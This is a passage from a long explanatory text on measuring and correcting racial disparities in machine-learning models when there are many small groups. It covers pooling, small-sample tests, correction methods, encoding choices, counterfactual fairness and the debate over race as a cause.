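A small group's rate is noisier, so it gets a smaller w. Suppose only 20 Native American people had applied for loans and four were approved. With the corrected variance from the original example, w is about 0.67, and the pooled rate is 0.25, compared with a raw rate of 0.20. With 200 applicants and the same raw rate, w is 0.95 and the pooled rate is 0.21.

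Pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it pulls the estimates for unusual groups toward those of the others. If the lender really approves only 20% of Native American applicants, pooling understates the disparity, especially when the group is small. An analyst who uses pooled rates should publish the original counts too.

Pooling is more informative for intersectional groups, because each one shares attributes with larger groups. Foulds and colleagues divided the people in the Adult dataset by sex, race and nationality (US or other). Their smallest group had five people, even after they merged Native Americans with "Other". One of their models predicts each group's rate from the separate effects of sex, race and nationality, then adjusts that prediction as far as the group's own data justify. So data on all women and all Black people can improve the estimate for Black women.

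Foulds and colleagues tested the estimates on people whose data the model had not used. Pooling reduced the average error from 0.458 to 0.438 with a tenth of the Adult training data, but only from 0.437 to 0.432 with all of it. In COMPAS, the reduction was smaller still, from 0.675 to 0.672 with a tenth of the data. They had merged the Asian, Native American and "Other" defendants, and they expect that pooling would have helped more if those groups had been kept separate.

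If nobody in a group was approved, as can happen in a small sample, the group's approval rate is zero and can't be the denominator of a ratio. A simple solution is to add one imaginary approval and one imaginary rejection to every group. A group with two applicants, both rejected, then has an estimated approval rate of 25%.

### Tests that adapt to group size

Ferrara and colleagues leave each group's rate alone and change the test for a disparity. Many audits report a violation whenever a gap exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.1, whether the group has 10 members or 10,000. Their method instead asks whether chance could plausibly explain the gap between a group and everyone else:

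1. Count the positive and negative predictions inside and outside the group, which gives four numbers.
2. If all four numbers are at least 30, calculate a 95% interval for the gap with the standard formula for large samples.
3. If any number is below 30, use a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all rates as equally likely and updates them with the data.
4. Report a violation if the interval excludes zero.

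They tried the method on models trained on Adult and COMPAS, with 20 random divisions of each dataset. The table below shows some of the results for Adult. Each gap is the difference in the rate of high-income predictions between the group and everyone else.

| Group | People | Large-sample interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 recorded as "Other" | 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
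| Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

The large-sample formula fails badly for the group of two. Its estimate of noise, r(1 − r) / n, is zero when everyone in a group has the same prediction, as if the group's rate were certain. Ordinary bootstrapping gives the same misleading interval, because redrawing from two identical predictions always gives the same rate. The two methods nearly agree for the larger groups.

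The cutoff of 30 is a rule of thumb, but the exact number has little effect on the results. Across all the groups and divisions of the Adult dataset, the method reported 1,159 violations with a cutoff of 1 and 1,097 with a cutoff of 30. The total then stayed almost constant as the cutoff rose to 1,000.

Applying the same steps to the real COMPAS scores gives the results below, in percentage points. A positive gap means the group received medium or high scores more often than everyone else.

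| Group | People | Gap from the rest | 95% interval | Interval used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 3,175 | +27 | +24 to +29 | Large-sample |
| Caucasian | 2,103 | −17 | −20 to −15 | Large-sample |
| Hispanic | 509 | −18 | −22 to −14 | Large-sample |
| Other | 343 | −26 | −30 to −21 | Large-sample |
| Asian | 31 | −22 | −33 to −5 | Bayesian |
| Native American | 11 | +28 | −2 to +46 | Bayesian |

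The interval for Native American defendants includes zero, so their high rate could be due to chance. The sample of 31 Asian defendants is large enough to show that they had medium or high scores less often than all other defendants combined. But just over half of those other defendants are Black. The Asian rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 40%, so it may not differ from the white rate of 33.1%.

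Some groups are too small for the test to detect any disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues calculated that if a model rejects half of all applicants, a group of 10 needs at least nine rejections before the test reports a violation. If the model rejects 90% of applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the test reports one.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. An auditor who tests 40 groups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about two violations by chance, even if the model treats everyone alike. A stricter level for each group reduces false alarms but makes real disparities in small groups even harder to detect.

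The test by Ferrara and colleagues treats a model as fair unless the data show otherwise, so a company with little data on a group is unlikely to fail. Luo and colleagues reverse the burden of proof. Their method returns a model only if it can show, at a chosen confidence level, that the largest gap is below a chosen limit. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found".

The data on Native American defendants in COMPAS would not trigger an alarm under the first approach but would prevent approval under the second, since a gap of 46 points is still plausible. Requiring proof of fairness protects small groups better, but it could also block a fair tool because the data include too few people from one group.

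Only more data can settle such cases. To estimate a rate near 20% with a margin of error of 5 percentage points, an analyst needs about 250 people from the group. A file with the same share of Native American defendants as COMPAS would need about 140,000 defendants to include 250 Native Americans. The analyst would have to combine records from many years or counties, then check whether the tool and the courts worked the same way in all of them.

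## Training and comparing fairness methods with several groups

When the data show a disparity, a developer can try to correct the model, but a correction that works on merged groups can meet its target without helping the people who are worst off. In the loan example, the lender approved 40% of white applicants and 37% of non-white applicants. Approving 60 more non-white applicants would close that gap, even if all 60 were Asian.

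| Group | Approval rate before | Approval rate after |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Non-white (merged) | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Asian | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| Black | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Native American | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The disparity between white and non-white applicants is now zero, but the largest gap between any two groups has grown from 0.30 to 0.375. This could easily happen in practice, because correction methods usually try to lose as little accuracy as possible. When a method needs to approve more non-white applicants, it loses the least accuracy by choosing those who scored just below the cutoff. If most of them are Asian, a method that uses only two groups will give most of the extra approvals to Asian applicants.

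### Three corrections for any number of groups

A developer can change the training data, the training process or the finished model's predictions. Each approach has a version that works with any number of groups.

Reweighing, one of the methods Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested, changes how much each training record counts. The weight for people in group a with outcome y is

weight = P(A = a) P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

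The weight for each combination of group and outcome is the share of records that would have both if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. Suppose a developer trains a model on the lender's past decisions. Black applicants are 25% of the total and the overall approval rate is 38.5%, so approved Black applicants would make up 9.6% of the records if race and approval were unrelated. They actually make up 7.5%, so each one gets a weight of 1.28.

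| Group | Approved, four groups | Rejected, four groups | Approved, two groups | Rejected, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Black | 1.28 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| Asian | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| Native American | 1.93 | 0.77 | 1.04 | 0.98 |

With four groups, the weighted approval rate is 38.5% for every group. With two groups, the weights make Asian approvals count for more, even though Asian applicants already have the highest approval rate. The weighted rates are then 52% for Asian, 31% for Black and 21% for Native American applicants.

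Reweighing has limits with any number of groups. If the lender has never approved anyone from a small group, the data has no approved record from that group to give more weight. Equal rates in the training data also don't guarantee equal rates in the predictions, since a model can learn the old pattern from other features, such as ZIP codes.

The second approach adds a fairness constraint for each group during training. For demographic parity, each group's rate must stay within a chosen tolerance ε of the overall rate:

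|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1)| ≤ ε, for every group a

With a tolerance of 0.02, the lender's original decisions pass when the developer codes applicants as white or non-white, because each group's rate is 0.015 from the overall rate. With four groups, only the rate for white applicants is within the tolerance.

Exponentiated gradient is a common way to train a model under such constraints:

1. Train an ordinary model.
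2. Measure how far each group is from the overall rate.
3. Raise the penalty for the constraints that the model violates.
4. Turn the penalties into new weights for the training records, and train again.
5. Repeat, then combine the models from the different rounds.

Adding groups adds penalties but doesn't change the training procedure. A constraint for a group of 200 people is as strict as one for a group of 2,000, so a small group can influence the model far more than its size suggests. This protects the group if its rate in the training data is accurate, but if that rate is due to chance, the model fits it anyway and may not meet the fairness target on new applicants.

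The third approach keeps the same model and sets a separate score cutoff for each group. To approve 38.5% of every group, the lender would rank the applicants within each group and approve the top 770 white, 385 Black, 308 Asian and 77 Native American applicants. The total stays at 1,540. Compared with the original decisions, 85 more Black and 37 more Native American applicants get loans, while 92 fewer Asian and 30 fewer white applicants do. The lender could instead approve every group at the original Asian rate of 50%, which would require 460 more loans.

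To satisfy equal opportunity, the developer uses data on past borrowers to set each group's cutoff so that the same share of creditworthy people in every group scores above it. Equalized odds is harder to satisfy, because a single cutoff per group usually can't equalize both the true and false positive rates. One solution is to change some predictions at random, with probabilities chosen for each group.

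Separate cutoffs for each group require the decision-maker to know each person's race, which rules them out for most US lenders. They also require a rule for multiracial applicants, since someone who counts as both Black and white would face two cutoffs. For a small group, the cutoff is uncertain. With 200 Native American applicants, the approval rate at a given cutoff has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 2 for the 2,000 white applicants.

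### Methods that need exactly two groups

Some corrections have no obvious version for several groups. Reject option classification approves people from the disadvantaged group whose scores are close to the cutoff and rejects those from the advantaged group. The developer therefore has to label every group as either advantaged or disadvantaged. If only white applicants are labeled advantaged in the loan example, the method favors Asian applicants, who already do best.

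Other methods accept only one protected attribute at a time. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) found no suitable way to extend two methods, LTDD and FairGenerate, to several attributes, and *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) left LTDD out of its tests on several attributes for the same reason. New methods may also be designed for two groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) defines disparity as one group's average benefit minus the other's, so its method would need a new definition of disparity to handle three groups.

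Papers don't always make clear which kinds of attribute a correction method accepts. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) proposes a standard information sheet that states whether a method accepts a binary attribute, an attribute with several categories, several attributes side by side, or a numerical attribute such as age.

Kobayashi and Nakao designed a workaround that lets a two-group method handle more groups. It works as follows for the four groups in the loan example:

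1. Make a separate dataset for each pair of groups, six in all.
2. Run the two-group correction on each pair.
3. For each applicant, collect the three results that involve their group. A Black applicant gets one from the comparison with each of the other groups.
4. Combine the results into a score.
5. Set a cutoff for each group that gives the highest accuracy while keeping the disparity below a chosen limit.

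The score in step 4 is

score = w × share of positive results + (1 − w) × average predicted probability

where w is the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of groups. With four groups, w is 0.75. If an applicant gets two positive results and one negative, with predicted probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.65.

Kobayashi and Nakao tested this on white and non-white men and women. In Adult, an uncorrected model's rates of high-income predictions for these groups differed from the overall rate by up to 0.28. With the workaround, one correction method reduced the largest deviation to 0.04. But when they set a limit too loose to have any effect, it was still 0.17, so most of the improvement from 0.17 to 0.04 came from choosing stricter cutoffs in step 5. The pattern was stronger for equalized odds, where the deviation was 0.19 without correction,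 0.16 with a loose limit and 0.03 with a strict one. A developer who already has scores and may use group cutoffs might get much of the benefit without the pairwise comparisons.

In Adult, the strict limit for equalized odds also lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) from 0.82 to 0.74. Accuracy barely changed in COMPAS. These tests don't show how well the workaround handles several races. With all six COMPAS races, one of the 15 pairs of races would contain only the 42 Asian and Native American defendants.

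### What more groups cost in accuracy

Defrance and colleagues compared ten correction methods on the Folktables public health insurance task. Nine accept several groups; Learning Fair Representations, which converts each record into a new form that hides the person's group, does not. Only two of the ten can treat sex, age and race as separate attributes at the same time. Treating attributes separately can still leave a subgroup unprotected. In a small example from Kobayashi and Nakao, a lender passes the four-fifths rule for both race and sex while rejecting every non-white woman.

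The table below gives the accuracy of six of the methods when required to keep demographic parity violations below a limit. A limit of 0.50 means that no group's rate may be more than 50% above or below the overall rate. The combined groups are combinations of sex, age and race. Defrance and colleagues merged the smaller racial groups. Without any correction, accuracy was 78.8%.

| Method | What it changes | Two groups, limit 0.10 | Combined groups, limit 1.00 | Combined groups, limit 0.50 |
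|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Parity | Cutoffs | 78.9% | 78.8% | 78.3% |
| Exponentiated Gradient | Training | 72.3% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| Fairret Norm | Training | 78.9% | 78.6% | Not reached |
| Label Flipping | Training data | 78.8% | 78.8% | Not reached |
| Data Repairer | Training data | 77.6% | 77.6% | Not reached |
| Learning Fair Representations | Training data | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

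More groups made the target harder to reach but didn't always make the model much less accurate. Five of these methods met a strict limit for two groups, but only Error Parity, which sets a cutoff for each group, and Exponentiated Gradient met even a loose limit of 0.50 for the combined groups. Error Parity lost just half a percentage point of accuracy. "Not reached" means that none of the settings tried was strong enough, so a more thorough search might find settings that work in some of these cases.

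The best method also depends on whether the model produces decisions or scores. For scores, Defrance and colleagues measured how often the model ranks a person who has public insurance above one who doesn't. Random guessing would get 50%. The Fairret KL method matched the uncorrected model's 81.2% at every limit tested, including for the combined groups. Error Parity, which is designed for yes-or-no decisions, fell to about 69%.

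Angelozzi and Arcolezi also found that methods that adjust finished predictions tended to give the best balance of fairness and accuracy. They trained their models on privacy-protected synthetic data and used only two groups, so their ranking may not hold with more groups.

Few tests isolate how much performance drops when racial categories are added. In an older test, *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (2019) removed information about all five races in the Adult dataset. The model's F1 score, which combines how many high earners it finds with how often its high-income predictions are right, fell from 0.64 to 0.42. Removing information about gender lowered the score less. A newer method, *MIFair* (2026), did better with groups defined by several attributes. It reports a 96% reduction in its disparity measure at its strongest setting, with an accuracy loss of at most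 9.1%. The two papers used different data and tasks, so the difference in their results doesn't show how much methods have improved.

Average accuracy also doesn't show which groups gain or lose. *Software Fairness Dilemma* applied seven methods to data with two binary attributes, which made four groups. The methods generally raised the rate of positive predictions for the two least privileged groups and lowered it for the most privileged, with mixed results for the remaining group. Developers should therefore publish each group's rates before and after a correction, as in the loan table above.

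Some of the accuracy that fairer models appear to lose may be due to biased data. Defrance and colleagues used a dataset of 856 students with both their actual school results and other people's guesses about whether they would succeed. They trained models on the guesses and found that fairer models were less accurate at predicting the guesses but more accurate at predicting the actual results. The protected attributes were sex and parents' education, but COMPAS could have a similar problem with race because its outcome depends partly on whom the police arrest.

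### Race as a model input

A developer may have to code race twice, once as a model input and once for testing the model, and the two codings can differ. For example, a model can use all six COMPAS race categories as inputs while its developer compares its results only between white and non-white defendants.

*Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes* (Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways to turn racial categories into numbers. One-hot encoding gives each race its own column, with a 1 for members and a 0 for everyone else. Target encoding replaces each race with the average outcome for that group in the training data. The table uses the paper's example of five defendants, where a positive outcome is a medium or high risk score.

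| Race | People | Positive outcomes | One-hot encoding | Target encoding | Target encoding with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Caucasian | 3 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Hispanic | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.20 |

Plain target encoding treats one person's outcome as typical of the whole group. Smoothing reduces this problem by moving small groups toward the overall rate, much like the pooled estimates used to measure disparities:

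encoded value = [n / (n + m)] × group's rate + [m / (n + m)] × overall rate

Here n is the number of people in the group and m sets the strength of the smoothing. The last column uses m = 1 and the overall rate of 0.4. Another option is to add random noise to the encoded values during training, so that the model relies on them less.

Mougan and colleagues tested one-hot and target encoding on a larger version of the COMPAS data with three kinds of model. Adding race as an input improved the predictions but increased disparities on all three fairness measures, sometimes as much as tenfold. Plain target encoding gave results close to those of one-hot encoding. Adding a moderate amount of noise removed most of the added disparity with only a small loss in overall performance. With very strong noise, the results were often close to those of a model without race. Smoothing had almost no effect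 on a model built from decision trees.

The overall loss was small, but it was much larger for some groups. As the noise increased, predictions became far worse for Asian and Native American defendants, who each made up less than 1% of the data, but only slightly worse for Black defendants. The noise therefore reduced disparities partly by making the model less informative about the smallest groups.

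More detailed categories can also create problems when a model uses them as inputs. Mougan and colleagues combined race with marital status, which produced 46 categories. In a model that used neither attribute as an input, the largest gap in true positive rates was 0.015 by race, 0.08 by marital status and 0.16 by the combination. Adding the combined category as an input widened the gap, although target encoding with enough noise reduced it again. Part of the largest gap across 46 categories is probably due to chance.

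### How the choice of groups changes model rankings

If two research teams code their data differently, they may disagree about which model is fairest. Simson and colleagues tested this with Bank Marketing, a dataset of sales calls by a Portuguese bank. The task is to predict whether a client will open a term deposit. Nine papers in their collection used the data in seven ways. Some used age as the protected attribute, while others used job or marital status. Those that used age divided it into two groups in three different ways.

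The team trained 13 models under each of the seven setups and ranked them by performance and by fairness. A rank correlation of 1 means two setups ranked the models in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.747 for performance (F1 score) and 0.04 for equalized odds. The second-fairest model in one setup was the second-least fair in another. The team's formula for equalized odds compares only true positive rates, so it is closer to what most researchers call equal opportunity. Fairness rankings were also unstable when the team compared methods designed to be fair, but demographic parity gave more stable rankings than equalized odds.

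None of the seven setups involved race, and they differed in more than how they coded groups. A model that treats old and young clients alike may not treat married and single clients alike, so rankings based on different attributes need not match. Some papers also used a different version of the dataset. The figure of 0.04 therefore doesn't measure the effect of recoding any one attribute, including race.

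The reason for the instability applies to race too. True positive rates are noisy because they are calculated only from the members of each group whose actual outcome is positive, and racial minorities are often much smaller than the groups in Bank Marketing. The experiment also shows that readers can't tell which test a paper ran just from knowing that it used Bank Marketing, and the same is true of COMPAS.

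Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) ran a similar experiment with race in *One Model Many Scores*. They trained models to predict public health insurance in Folktables under 61,440 combinations of design choices, then evaluated each model in 28 ways. Some evaluations compared white people with everyone else, while others used the largest gap between any two of the nine racial groups. They also varied whether small groups stayed in the test data and whether the test covered everyone or only a subset, such as residents of Los Angeles.

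The equalized odds gap can range from 0 to 1. For 94.5% of the models, it varied by at least 0.9 depending only on how the model was evaluated. One fairly typical model had a gap of 0.638 with separate racial groups and the full test data, but zero under another evaluation. Grouping people as white and non-white consistently hid unequal treatment of smaller groups.

Part of this range must come from tiny samples, since the smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the training data. If only one or two people in such a group have public insurance, its true positive rate can easily be 0 or 1, which pushes the largest gap toward its maximum. Evaluating the groups separately therefore gives a more complete result, but not always a more accurate one. A dishonest developer could report only whichever evaluation makes a model look fair.

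### Repeating an analysis under several codings

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern call their approach multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers repeat an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices. An analyst who is mainly concerned about race can use a smaller version:

1. List the defensible codings before seeing any results, and name the one that best fits the harm under study.
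2. Keep the model, the test data and the fairness measure the same, and change only the coding.
3. Report the result for every coding, with group sizes and margins of error.
4. When comparing several models, check whether their order changes.

The loan example shows why the last step is useful. Correction A approves 60 more Asian applicants, as before. Correction B approves 40% of white and Asian applicants and 38% of Black and Native American applicants.

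| Comparison | No correction | Correction A | Correction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and non-white | 0.03 | 0 | 0.012 |
| Black and white only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Largest gap among four groups | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.02 |

Someone who tested only white against non-white applicants would choose A, which does not help Black or Native American applicants. B does much better in the other two comparisons.

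The analyst shouldn't average results from different codings or treat their range as a margin of error, because each coding compares different groups. A disparity between Black and white applicants matters even if it disappears when the analyst merges groups. If a disparity appears only when one small group is coded separately, the analyst should name that group and check whether chance could explain the gap.

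Testing a finished model under another coding takes little work, since the predictions stay the same. If the coding also affects training, the developer has to train a new model for each version, which can take a lot of computation when many other choices vary too. Training models for only a sample of the combinations may be enough. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern estimated how much each choice mattered from a random 1% of their results and got almost the same estimates as from the full set, with an average correlation of 0.996, although the sample was much less reliable for ranking the minor choices.

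## Asking a causal question about race

Testing a model under several codings shows which groups it treats differently, but not whether race is the reason. To find out, many researchers ask what the model would have decided if the same person had been of another race.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this question into a definition. A prediction is counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same one as a member of any other group:

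P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

X stands for the person's other recorded features, and Ŷ(a′) is the prediction they would have received in group a′. The equation must hold for every outcome y and every group a′, so the definition works for any number of groups. Kusner and colleagues often assume a binary attribute for simplicity, though. In *The Fairness Field Guide*, Carey and Wu (2022) also code people as marginalized or non-marginalized.

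A binary coding gives each COMPAS defendant one alternative race to check, while the file's six categories give each defendant five.

### What changes along with race

Counterfactual fairness doesn't hold everything else about a person fixed. Kusner and colleagues hold fixed only the things that race doesn't affect. Given a causal model, the calculation has three steps:

1. Use the person's race and recorded features to estimate background factors that race doesn't affect.
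2. Change the person's race in the model.
3. Recalculate every feature that depends on race, then the prediction.

A predictor that uses only the background factors passes automatically, but the estimates of those factors depend on how the analyst codes race. Suppose heavier policing adds two arrests to every Black defendant's record, one to every Hispanic defendant's, and none to anyone else's. The four defendants below behaved alike, and each would have one arrest if the police treated everyone as they treat white people.

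| Defendant | Recorded arrests | Estimate with four groups | Estimate with two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Hispanic | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Asian | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The last column assumes that 60% of non-white defendants are Black, 30% are Hispanic and 10% are Asian. The two-group model therefore subtracts the average of 1.5 extra arrests from every non-white defendant's record. This makes the Black defendant look like the highest risk of the four and gives the Asian defendant an impossible negative number of arrests. A tool built on these estimates would still pass a test of counterfactual fairness that used the same two groups.

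Kusner and colleagues tried a similar correction on data from 21,790 US law students. They removed the average differences by race and sex from the students' entrance exam scores and earlier grades, then used what was left to predict first-year grades. The prediction error rose from 0.873 with all the original data to 0.918, a fairly small loss of accuracy.

They also modeled 38,609 police stops of men in New York City in 2014. In their model, arrests depend on a man's race and on an unmeasured factor they call "criminality". The police made 5,659 arrests. According to the model, there would have been 3,722 if every man had been white and 6,439 if every man had been Black Hispanic. The effect of changing race therefore depends on which race is chosen for the comparison.

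These numbers are better as an illustration than as estimates, and Kusner and colleagues don't claim a solid theoretical basis for the model. The model treats criminality as unrelated to race, so if every man were white, the arrest rate should be close to the actual white rate of 12.1%. That would mean about 4,670 arrests, roughly 950 more than Kusner and colleagues report.

### The argument against treating race as a cause

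Some critics think that questions about changing a person's race don't make sense. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An effect is the difference between two well-defined conditions for the same person.
2. To isolate the effect of race, an analyst must be able to change race separately from the other variables in the causal model.
3. Some of those variables, such as schooling and neighborhood, partly make up what race is, so nobody can change race separately from them.
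4. A causal model therefore can't measure an effect of race.

The premise about well-defined conditions comes from the statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin, whose slogan was "no causation without manipulation". *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) and *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) developed the rest of the argument.

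**An effect needs a well-defined change.** A patient is the same person whether or not they take a drug. Holland argued that attributes such as race are different, because changing one would produce a different person. Kohler-Hausmann uses the example of the comedian Eddie Murphy, who wore makeup in a 1984 television sketch to see how New Yorkers would treat him as a white man. Makeup could change how strangers saw him, but if he had been white from birth, his education, speech and humor might also have been different, and it is unclear which of these to change in the comparison.

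The slogan is too strict if it means that someone must be able to make the change. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that researchers can't force people to smoke, but can still estimate the harm from smoking by comparing similar smokers and nonsmokers. Kohler-Hausmann also accepts that practical limits don't settle whether a causal question can be asked. But the analyst must still specify what changes and what it changes to.

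A binary coding often leaves open which race or ethnicity a person would have had instead. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, discuss the statement "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." The statement doesn't specify which group Nora would have belonged to, and even if it did, the analyst would still have to decide what else about her would change.

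That choice can decide a legal case even when the attribute has only two values. In 2020 the US Supreme Court heard the case of a man fired for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

**The analyst must be able to change race separately from the other variables in the model.** Causal models require this, which is called modularity, because otherwise the analyst can't tell which variable produced the outcome. For example, nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its exact shade, so it makes no sense to ask how the color affects the shade.

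Kasirzadeh and Smart describe the counterfactual person as the same in every respect except race. This is stricter than the definition by Kusner and colleagues, which lets test scores or arrests change if race affects them. But their definition still requires modularity, which means the analyst must be able to change race without rewriting the model's equation for how race affects arrests or its separate equation for how arrests affect the score.

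Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that race and sex consist partly of other features, such as social practices and beliefs. They use religion as an example. Attending Sunday Mass is part of what being Catholic means, rather than a separate event that being Catholic causes. If all Catholics went to Saturday services at a synagogue instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing.

How far this applies to race is disputed. On what philosophers call a thin view, appearance and ancestry alone determine a person's race, although society decides which features matter. Schooling and neighborhood can then be effects of race, and the causal question makes sense. On a thick view, social position is also part of race. The philosopher Charles Mills lists seven criteria for race, including appearance, ancestry, culture, experience and how people identify themselves.

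Mossé and colleagues note that a thin view does not easily account for people who pass as another race, or whose race changes when they move to another country. A thick view may seem to imply that people could change race by moving house or attending a historically Black university. Its defenders reply that many features together determine race, so changing one is rarely enough to change a person's race.

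Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also defend the thick view with an example. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is unfair, but the wrong differs from racial discrimination because society ranks people by race and not by earlobes. They conclude that social meaning must be part of what race is. The example doesn't rule out the thin view, though, because someone who holds that view could agree that the ranking makes racial discrimination especially wrong, yet treat it as a fact about how society responds to appearance and ancestry.

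The strength of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument also depends on the size of the change. They accept that one Catholic can stop attending Mass without changing what Catholicism is. Similarly, sending an employer a few invented résumés doesn't change what race means in the United States. Their argument is much stronger against a question about giving all Black and white Americans the same neighborhoods and incomes, because such a large change could alter what the categories mean.

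One proposal is to diagram the practices and beliefs that make up a category such as race, then debate which ways of acting on them are wrong. The diagram could help a researcher decide what to vary in an experiment, but someone would still have to measure how an employer or model behaves. A binary coding would make the diagram hard to draw because "non-white" combines groups that have very different histories and would each need their own diagram.

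### Changing only the signal of race

Defenders of causal methods have tried to find a question that avoids these problems. The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed defining the treatment as the race that a decision-maker perceives, for example when an employer reads an application or an officer approaches a car. Everything that happened earlier, including the applicant's schooling, stays the same. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), this is now the main way causal researchers define the effect of race. They add that researchers commonly equate this effect with "disparate treatment" discrimination, so these studies can help establish or discredit a claim in court.

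Résumé experiments work this way. In a well-known study from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan randomly put Black-sounding or white-sounding names on résumés and sent them to employers. White names received 50% more callbacks. The difference between the two résumés is well defined:

effect = P(callback | white name) − P(callback | Black name)

The result applies only to this contrast, and doesn't show how the same employers would treat Hispanic or Asian applicants.

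Adding groups also makes the experiment much larger. Suppose white names receive callbacks 9% of the time and Black names 6%. By the usual formula, a researcher needs about 1,200 résumés per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Six groups make 15 pairs, and using a stricter significance level to account for testing all 15 raises the requirement to about 2,200 résumés per group. The total grows from about 2,400 résumés for two groups to about 13,000 for six. A researcher who can't send that many should choose a few contrasts in advance instead of merging the groups.

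The method also assumes that decision-makers all interpret a signal the same way, which is more doubtful for some groups than for others. Kohler-Hausmann describes a case the US Justice Department brought against the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina, for discriminating against Latinos. An expert had two observers watch traffic and record which drivers broke the law and which looked Hispanic. In 2015 the judge excluded the study because it had no standard for deciding who looked Hispanic. He noted that similar studies had used more reliable methods and compared Black drivers with everyone else.

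In the same case, another expert analyzed 20,059 traffic stop forms to see whether deputies treated Latino drivers more harshly after stopping them. The judge objected that the analysis ignored differences such as how drivers behaved toward the deputies. But the timing of that behavior matters, because a driver may be hostile in response to a deputy's hostility. In that case, controlling for the driver's behavior could remove part of the discrimination from the estimate.

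Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, who study race and causal inference, describe the treatment as a signal of race because experimenters control the signal but not what the decision-maker perceives. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger argues that a name can signal a person's race without being part of it, so researchers can change the name separately.

Mossé and colleagues object that schools, neighborhoods and social class can also signal race. If all of these are only signals, little remains of race beyond appearance and ancestry, which a supporter of the thick view won't accept. They also cite evidence that a name can change how a reader interprets the rest of a résumé. In the 2004 experiment, a better résumé raised callbacks more for white names than for Black names. The experiment is still valid, because the employer's new interpretation is part of the response to the name, but it can't show what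 the employer would have done if the rest of the résumé had kept the same meaning.

An experiment can also use applicants who are rare in real life. If a résumé is typical of white people, the same résumé with a Black-sounding name may describe very few Black people. The comparison can still test whether an employer treats equal résumés equally, but it may not represent most Black applicants. Finding one résumé that is typical of all six groups would be harder than finding one that is typical of two.

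Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that their approach depends on a "willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". An employer may pass a résumé test but still require a degree that earlier discrimination made harder for some groups to get.

### The many versions of "non-white"

A name on a résumé can't signal only that the applicant is non-white, because any name the researcher picks will suggest a particular group. The result of an experiment comparing white with non-white names therefore depends on which names the researcher puts in the non-white pool. Suppose an employer calls back 9% of applicants with white names, 6% with Black names, 7% with Hispanic names and 10% with Asian names. The callback rate for white names would be 3 percentage points higher than for a non-white pool of only Black names, but 1 point lower than for a pool of only Asian names.

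| Names in the non-white pool | Callback rate | White rate minus non-white rate |
|---|---|---|
| All Black | 6.0% | 3.0 points |
| One-third from each group | 7.7% | 1.3 points |
| 60% Asian, 20% Black, 20% Hispanic | 8.6% | 0.4 points |
| All Asian | 10.0% | −1.0 point |

The employer behaves in the same way in every row. Statisticians would say that the treatment has multiple versions, and the estimate is an average over them:

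effect = P(callback | white name) − Σ w(v) P(callback | name from group v)

Here w(v) is the share of names from group v in the pool. The estimate makes sense if the researcher reports the shares and has a reason for them, such as matching the local workforce. Without that information, another team can't repeat the experiment. Reporting each group's callback rate avoids the problem.

The same problem affects counterfactual fairness. If a model codes race as white or non-white, the counterfactual for a white applicant combines what the model has learned about several groups. That counterfactual can change with the training data, even if employers treat each group as before.

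Even when each racial group is coded separately, researchers can signal membership in the same group in different ways. Mossé and colleagues note that a researcher could make a résumé suggest a Black applicant by changing "Greg" to "Jamal" or "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. Employers may respond differently to the two changes, because the second also affects the apparent quality of the degree. Names can also suggest different social classes, so a researcher can use several names for each group and check whether the results agree.

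### Race as a bundle of separable parts

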